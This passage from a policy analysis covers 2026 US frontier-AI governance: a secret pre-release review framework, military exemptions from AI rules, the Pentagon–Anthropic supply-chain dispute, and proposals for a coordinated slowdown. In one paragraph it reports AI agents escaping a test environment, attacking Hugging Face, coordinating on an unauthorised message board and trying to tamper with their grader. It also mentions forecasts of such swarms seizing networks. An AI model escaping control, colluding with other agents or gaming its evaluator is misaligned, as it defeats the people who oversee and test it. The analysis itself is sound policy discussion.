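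Whether OpenAI could have refused is disputed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system involuntary licensing in practice, and Conner argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing alone is weak evidence of a threat, but Kessler's remark in July is better evidence because he runs the bureau that would carry one out. A request is in one respect worse for a company than a licensing system, because a refused licence is a formal decision that the company might challenge.

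Who chooses the partners is also disputed. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) said in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

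Both accounts could be true if companies join freely but officials then control the list. Government records released in a later lawsuit suggest this happens. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of withheld documents that includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September. According to the index, the messages identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model, and the names come from confidential customer lists that the government received. Companies therefore seem to propose partners and officials seem to approve them, but the index does not show how often officials reject one.

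Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to leading AI companies three days later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Companies reportedly submit a nearly finished model, which officials from several agencies examine in a high-security environment. Even the developer's staff may have limited access during the review.

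Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. Reviewing a closed model uses up some of the time that restricted access is supposed to provide. If open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, a full 30-day review uses about 15% of that lead before any partner outside the government can start repairs.

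The White House has kept the text private since August. An official told reporters that even if things were unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), including the seven-page framework.

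As of early December 2026, the framework still appears to be unpublished, and no court seems to have ruled on the refusal. Officials met six AI companies on 3 December to discuss a separate safety accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives new dates for company audits but mentions no plan to publish the framework.

### What needs to be secret

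Officials have a good reason to keep some of the review secret. Publishing details of the tests would show sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it overlooks. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls this the best argument for secrecy. Developers could also train their models to pass the published tests. The White House has argued that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret and that the tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

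These arguments apply much better to some kinds of information than to others:

| Information | Harm from publishing it | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and attack methods | Developers train for them; attackers learn what officials miss | Whether the tests are any good |
| Unfixed software flaws | Attackers use them | Whether anyone is repairing them |
| Exact cut-off for a covered model | Developers aim just below it | Whether officials treat similar models alike |
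| Kinds of ability that lead to review | Slight | Whether officials missed a model |
| Deadlines, appeals and who decides | Almost none | Whether officials follow their own rules |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Applicants tailor their applications | Whether rivals get equal treatment |
| Partners' names | Thieves learn whom to target; companies reveal customers | Whether officials favour their friends |

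Whether to publish the exact cut-off for review is a hard question. If the government reviewed any model that completed at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks, a developer who knew this could adjust a model until it scored 58%. Keeping the cut-off secret would prevent that, but would leave developers unable to plan.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades the government has published numerical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI equivalent might be a public threshold for the computing used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in an earlier federal rule, followed by secret tests for dangerous abilities. De Mooy acknowledges that computing power is only a rough way to decide which models to review, because further training that takes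 little computing power can make a model much more capable. But developers would know when to expect a review without learning how to cheat on the tests.

Partners' names are less sensitive than the government suggests. Anthropic named eleven Project Glasswing partners in April. A small water company with few security staff may have good reason to stay anonymous, but that does not justify hiding every name, and it is even less of a reason to hide the criteria.

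The government's critics accept most of this distinction. Twenty-eight organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they concede that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but insist on seeing the standards, requirements, structure and "operational details". That last phrase is too broad, since it could include details that would help an attacker. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) is more careful. It seeks the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

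To justify withholding the whole framework, the government has to show that none of its seven pages contains anything it could safely release separately. The government claims that none does, but this is hard to believe because the executive order already discloses who makes the key decision and how long the government's early access can last. The October refusal also relied partly on the exemption for classified information, though the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless.

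The government's reasons for hiding its legal authority have even less to do with safety. The only record it identified about that authority was a draft of the executive order from May. According to Bot Mutiny, the government withheld the draft under an exemption for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice, and did not claim that releasing it would endanger national security.

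In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 13 October), Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials could answer all three questions without revealing any tests. The last question matters for safety because the UK's AISI has supplied much of the independent evidence about American models. If the rules delay or block its access, governments lose a second opinion. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, which often criticizes the administration and also signed the coalition letter, but the questions would be just as relevant under a president it supported.

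### Who gains from unpublished rules

In its letter, the coalition says a framework shared only with the largest AI companies could entrench their models. There is good evidence that access was unequal. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to see the details. According to The Next Web, Semafor reported that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

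It is less clear that this has harmed the excluded developers. The rules apply only to the most capable closed models, which few small companies build, and the companies that know the rules also face the delay. Nolan reports that some people expect the omission of open weights to help challengers because they would face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will choose closed models because they seem "government-approved". The developer most likely to be harmed is one close to the frontier that officials did not brief, since it might have to postpone a launch by a month without having planned for it. Officials could solve most of that problem by briefing the developer privately.

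A briefing would not help the trusted partners' competitors. A security company with early access can improve its products while its rivals wait. About 100 organisations had access by early August, according to De Mooy. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Nobody appears to have measured the value of membership, and GPT-5.6's partners had the model to themselves for less than two weeks.

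The potential for favouritism may matter more than the average advantage. Conner imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic one, or delaying a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But if the names and criteria stay secret, it would be hard for outsiders to find out, or for an honest official to prove that a choice was fair. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the June approvals to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

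### Secret programmes that still have overseers

The United States already lets some outsiders examine secret information without publishing it. These arrangements have sometimes worked badly, but they show that information can be kept from the public and still be scrutinized.

Congress created the House and Senate intelligence committees in the 1970s after investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies. The committees can question officials and read classified material, but their members usually cannot tell voters what they learn. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, and Wyden could not correct him without revealing a secret. In 2021 Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich had to ask intelligence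 officials to declassify an oversight board's report on the CIA, in a letter described in the Justice Department's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

Congress established the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, and intelligence agencies generally need its approval to target an American inside the country. The court can refuse, but its judges usually hear only the government's side. From 2006 they approved the bulk collection of phone records, which the public learned about only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court, hearing both sides, ruled that the law did not authorise the programme. Congress then provided for outside experts to argue before the surveillance court in important cases, but the court still depends on what officials tell it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17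 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

The court also has no say over much of the agencies' surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers, explains that the government claims inherent presidential power to spy on foreigners abroad, and that courts have generally declined to hear challenges. A court for AI restrictions could have a similar gap. It could have reviewed the June order against Anthropic, but it would have no order to review when a company "voluntarily" limits a model at officials' request.

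A third method is to publish an unclassified report and put the secrets in a classified annex. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August offered to receive its answers in this form. This method suits the AI framework well because most of the disputed information concerns procedure. But officials can move embarrassing material into the annex. A congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 finished its report in December 2002, but 28 pages on possible Saudi links to the hijackers stayed classified until July 2016.

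De Mooy proposes that the government publish each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and that it give prompt notice of any restriction. Officials who failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. The figures would include a request like the one about GPT-5.6 only if officials had to count informal requests as well as formal orders. Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Neither proposal has been tried on frontier AI, and the record of the intelligence committees suggests that a duty to report is weak unless somebody checks whether the reports are true.

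Federal courts could check this secrecy without any new institution. In a lawsuit over public records, a judge can read the disputed documents in private. The judge could then decide whether the government can safely release any of the seven-page framework, and the review itself would not reveal test questions to an attacker.

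## Exemptions for the military and national security

The government has rules for reviewing frontier models, though the public cannot read them. Legislators often exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies from ordinary AI rules altogether. Supporters of these exemptions argue that ordinary scrutiny would make a country less safe by exposing or slowing its defences. In 2026 the Pentagon also demanded that Anthropic, one of its suppliers, exempt it from the company's terms, and punished the company when it refused.

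### What the legal texts leave out

| Rules | What they leave out | Who decides that the exemption applies | What still binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | At first, the state or company concerned; courts if someone sues | National law, human rights treaties, the law of war |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | National defence; also national security, if a state chooses | Each state | International law, including human rights law |
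| US rules for federal agencies, April 2025 | AI that forms part of a national security system | The agency that runs the system | The Constitution, surveillance statutes, the law of war, Pentagon directives |

The EU exemption covers AI used "exclusively" for military or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A private contractor can therefore benefit as well as an army. But a company that sells the same product to an army and a police force must make it comply with the act, although the army's own use remains exempt. The official reasons in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* are mostly about jurisdiction. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and international law already covers military activity. Neither reason shows that safety requires an exemption, and each member state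 could still write its own rules.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that it obeys international law and respects its own democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption".

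The United States has no general AI statute. The nearest equivalent is a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, which does not cover national security systems. It directs agencies to test AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops, but not routine payroll or personnel software.

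A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, so a promise to use AI only lawfully does not rule them out.

### The case for exemption

Disclosure can harm an army more than it harms a bank. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their limitations, report serious incidents and, in most cases, enter the system in a public database. If an enemy learns that a system for identifying tanks fails against a certain camouflage pattern, it can paint its tanks in that pattern.

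Review also takes time. If enemy jamming forced a drone maker to update its software every two weeks, and a regulator needed six weeks to check each update, the drones at the front would always be about three versions behind. Soldiers may die waiting for a working drone, whereas a bank that waits six weeks for a better lending model loses some money.

An adversary may not accept such limits. A rule that binds only one side could change who wins a war without making the war more humane, and the winner might then abolish the rule.

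Finally, armed forces exempt from AI law are still bound by the laws of war. Soldiers may not target civilians, commanders must take precautions to spare them, and courts can try both soldiers and commanders for war crimes. States that joined the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check that each new weapon is lawful. Civilian AI regulators know little about combat and might issue instructions that conflict with these duties.

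### The critics' case

Most of these arguments justify something narrower than a complete exemption. Secrets can be protected without one, as the AI Act already does by having police and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of its database. The law of war applies to armed conflict, so it does not restrain a security service that uses AI in peacetime to search its own citizens' messages. The argument from adversaries is also weak for such surveillance, because refusing to profile its own voters would not obviously make a country more likely to lose a war.

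The AI Act exempts national security but not public security. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out that the two are hard to distinguish. Software that searches station cameras for terrorists could serve both, and its operator has a reason to label it national security, which carries fewer duties. The essay also argues that the exemption departs from earlier EU case law. In a 2020 ruling on phone and internet records, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

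ECNL (2023), a European non-profit that works on civic freedoms, argued during negotiations on the convention that human rights treaties already let a state restrict rights for national security if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Those conditions require a government to justify each restriction, and a blanket exemption removes that requirement.

The exempt users can also do the most damage. Armies and intelligence agencies can kill, detain and spy on a scale that few businesses could match, and they would be the most likely instruments of the AI-enabled coups discussed earlier. Critics have less evidence of what exempt agencies do with AI, partly because the agencies do not publish it. In *Cop out*, which criticises the act's security exemptions, Statewatch lists possible uses such as assigning asylum seekers to detention centres, but it knew of no government doing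 this.

### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets without a person's approval.

These were a supplier's terms rather than public oversight, since no statute required them and no inspector checked them. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could also have dropped them at any time without consulting the Americans they were meant to protect.

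In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

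Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found the two threats inconsistent, because one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. An official who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying software, even if, as Hegseth's defenders could argue, a supplier's terms are most dangerous when the military cannot do without the product. The morning after the designation, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him that "we are very close here".

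### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Both required him to declare in writing that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available.

| Issue | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
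| Whether it covers Anthropic | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Milder measures | Nothing in the record says which ones the Pentagon considered | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
| Warning the company | The Pentagon should have done so first | Doing so afterwards was enough |

Both courts could be right about whom the statutes cover, because the statutes are worded differently. The judges also disagreed about the facts. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the federal appeals court in Washington relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government requests and on a dispute about its use in an overseas military operation.

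Both look less serious in the California record. The refusals described there came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a contractor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

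The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after the Pentagon had installed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. Tests might miss a well-hidden behaviour, but that is true of every supplier's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands.

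The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. Judge Lin agreed that it could choose any supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much, and that reviewing Claude system by system would have been slow and costly. Ending the contract alone would not have kept Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, so some further rule may have been justified. But Hegseth had no good security reason to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as he did in his first announcement.

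Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist a contractor for enforcing lawful limits in good faith. *National Law Review* adds that the majority's reading could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

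The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

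On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

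### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If five suppliers each wrote their own limits, officers would have to follow five sets of terms, and a company that forbids surveillance might later refuse to help defend an ally. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

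The government's best evidence is its negotiator's account of a meeting in December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander can plan around a fixed limit, but can't know in advance how a phone call made during an attack will turn out.

Anthropic had a good reason for its limit on autonomous weapons. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for such work, and a manufacturer often knows best how its product fails. Anthropic's case for limiting surveillance was partly political. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. That is a serious argument for changing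 the law, but an AI company has no special authority to decide what the law should be.

Even so, a company that declines to take part does not impose its view on a buyer who can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The "veto" is therefore less of a threat to the military, but it also offers less protection, because the military can use another company's model for the work Anthropic forbids. This makes Anthropic's refusal easier to defend as a right not to sell than as a way to keep the public safe.

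A statute could bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons last summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include limits in the annual defence bill for 2027, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in November.

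### Narrower measures

#### Expiry dates

If an exemption has an expiry date, its supporters must defend it again to keep it. The clause that the National Security Agency used to collect phone records in bulk expired in June 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection when it renewed the clause. But Congress has renewed Section 702, a 2008 law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite evidence that officials had misused it to search for Americans' messages. An expiry date for a military AI exemption would probably achieve more if renewal required new evidence, such as the system's error rate in use.

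#### Written waivers

Under a waiver process, the rules apply unless a named official explains why a particular system cannot meet one of them. The 2025 US memorandum lets civilian agencies waive a rule when following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct their work. In emergencies, the AI Act lets police start using a high-risk system before its assessment if they request permission without undue delay, but they must stop and discard the results if the authority refuses. A similar rule for armies would answer much of the argument about speed, although an army could not reverse an air strike if the authority later refused permission.

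Hegseth's finding against Anthropic did not name any milder measures he had considered, which shows how a written justification can become a formality. A useful waiver would list the rejected alternatives and go to someone outside the chain of command who could cancel it.

#### Cleared inspectors

Secrecy is least convincing as a reason to exclude inspectors who have security clearance. The Pentagon already trusts some outsiders with secrets, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. If cleared inspectors found that a targeting system mistakes ambulances for trucks, they could report the flaw to the army without revealing it to the enemy.

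Their independence is harder to secure. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, including the Pentagon's. Inspectors may hesitate to criticise a programme the president values if he can remove them at will. Fixed terms and a duty to report to Congress would help if the courts enforced them.

#### Closed courts

Unlike most inspectors, a court can order an agency to stop, but lawsuits are slow. The appeals court in Washington ruled 206 days after Hegseth signed the designation and more than three weeks after the Pentagon's original deadline for removing Claude.

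The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation during an active military conflict. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI. A court might give more weight to someone's life or liberty, but an exempt system is likely to do the most harm in wartime, when judges are least willing to intervene.

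Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, but a person whom a secret system wrongly marks as a terrorist may never find out. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal partly solves this problem by accepting complaints from people who cannot prove that anyone spied on them, and by hearing secret evidence in closed sessions. That model could work for domestic surveillance. For weapons, inspection before use matters more, because a lawsuit cannot help someone who has already been killed.

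None of these measures fully addresses the argument about adversaries. If following a limit would cause a country to lose a war, a cleared inspector who enforced it perfectly would make things worse. That risk is a reason for legislators to write different rules for weapons, but not to exempt weapons from outside scrutiny. It also gives legislators little reason to exempt domestic surveillance.

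## A slowdown led by the largest AI companies, with antitrust relief

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help rival AI companies coordinate a slowdown. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so he wanted a narrow waiver. He also wanted the government to regulate frontier AI companies and to be able to block their models. Critics suspect that both the waiver and the regulation would protect the companies already in the lead.

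### The three essays

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. It proposed that independent testers check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with protections against political favouritism.

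The July attack on Hugging Face made the subject more urgent. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped from their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's computers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

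The attack hurt nobody and did little damage. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a more capable swarm with the same faults might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. The attack is good evidence that agents can escape and cooperate against their developer's wishes, but the forecast is Amodei's extrapolation. He also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since the summer.

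The September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government mediation or antitrust waivers. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

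On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail:

- Risk assessment: a company assesses a new frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can stop their release, training or internal use.
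- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company has to admit them.
- A speed limit: for 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve its next ones, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait.
- Pacing: a regulator blocks models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no figures for these levels.

The proposal in the June essay would have let the government stop a model's release. The November principles also cover training and internal use, which is an improvement because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

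Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the speed limit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that AI is six generations of Claude away from the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because a company could use older AI to keep improving its next model during each wait.

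Others want a ban rather than a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build such AI first, and because he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the second reason without arguing for it. If companies can't build such AI safely, a slower pace would only postpone the disaster.

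### Whether one company can slow down alone

Amodei argues that no company can slow down enough by itself, so the companies need either an agreement or a law that binds them all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies would be safer if they all slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic thought that stopping alone would mainly change which company was in front.

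Companies have written the same reasoning into their safety policies. Anthropic's earlier policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it, on the assumption that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce it. The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it could not show that the risks were under control, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

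Companies are candid about competitive pressure in these clauses, but the clauses can also add to it. If each of five companies uses the other four's models as its baseline, each can conclude that its own model adds little risk, and all five can lower their safeguards together.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, replied that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission. He is right about the law, since each company decides when to train and release its own models. The companies' conduct also partly supports him. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says it also held Mythos back for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack. In September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its standards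 in alignment tests, Reuters reported.

None of this shows that a company would slow down for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. Six weeks is about 12% of one year or 6% of two. He also describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

If a company slows down and its nearest rival does not, the rival catches up once the total delay equals the company's lead, whether the company stops outright or just works more slowly. Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted only weeks last spring. If every American company slowed down, the relevant lead would be the one over China, which Finke put at about seven months. Working at two-thirds of their normal speed, the American companies would use up that lead in 21 months.

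Coordination therefore makes a much longer delay possible, which supports Amodei's claim. But seven months is less than the year or two he wants. To get the rest, the US would need an international agreement or a way to slow China down, and Amodei favours tighter controls on chip exports. The argument also assumes that a company losing its lead would be dangerous, not merely unprofitable. A company that trusted its nearest rival as much as itself would have no safety reason to stay ahead.

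### Regulatory capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern usually called regulatory capture. A rule can bring large gains to a few companies while costing each member of the public too little to notice. Among other things, an industry may seek barriers to new competitors and limits on substitutes for its products. Stigler found, for example, that American states in the 1930s tended to allow heavier trucks where trucks competed less with the railways.

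Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce antitrust law. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stigler's theory suggests why the combination is more worrying than either request alone. When companies agree to hold back their products, a newcomer can usually take their customers, but the agreement can last if regulation keeps newcomers out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts this result.

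#### Fixed costs and thresholds

The cost of following a rule often depends little on a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

Anthropic answers that its proposals spare small companies. For example, according to a defence of its record published by The Code, SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, completely exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. That overstates the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a frontier model escapes the heaviest duties but must still publish a report on the model and disclose critical safety incidents.

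Even so, a threshold deals with much of the problem. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same $20 million would be only 4%. A threshold does less for open-weight developers, who offer a substitute for the leading companies' services. If regulators could block dangerous models, an open-weight developer would have to satisfy them before release, because it could not recall the model afterwards.

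Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. An agreement that slowed every company equally would preserve that lead. But Amodei's speed limit would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones. It would hold back the leaders and let others catch up, so that part of his plan is hard to explain as self-interest.

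#### Who checks the companies

Evaluators are useful only if they are free to report bad news. The American Conservative notes that METR, a non-profit that Amodei suggests as an evaluator, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

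METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so its link to Anthropic is indirect. The Accenture contract is more worrying, if the figure is right, because a firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

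Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to the government. A regulator could copy that arrangement by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all frontier companies. Evaluators also need access, and thezvi complains that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Critics can also point to Anthropic's lobbying. According to thezvi, a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model. But in the November essay, Amodei says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. The next bill Anthropic backs will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

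### The FRONTIER Act

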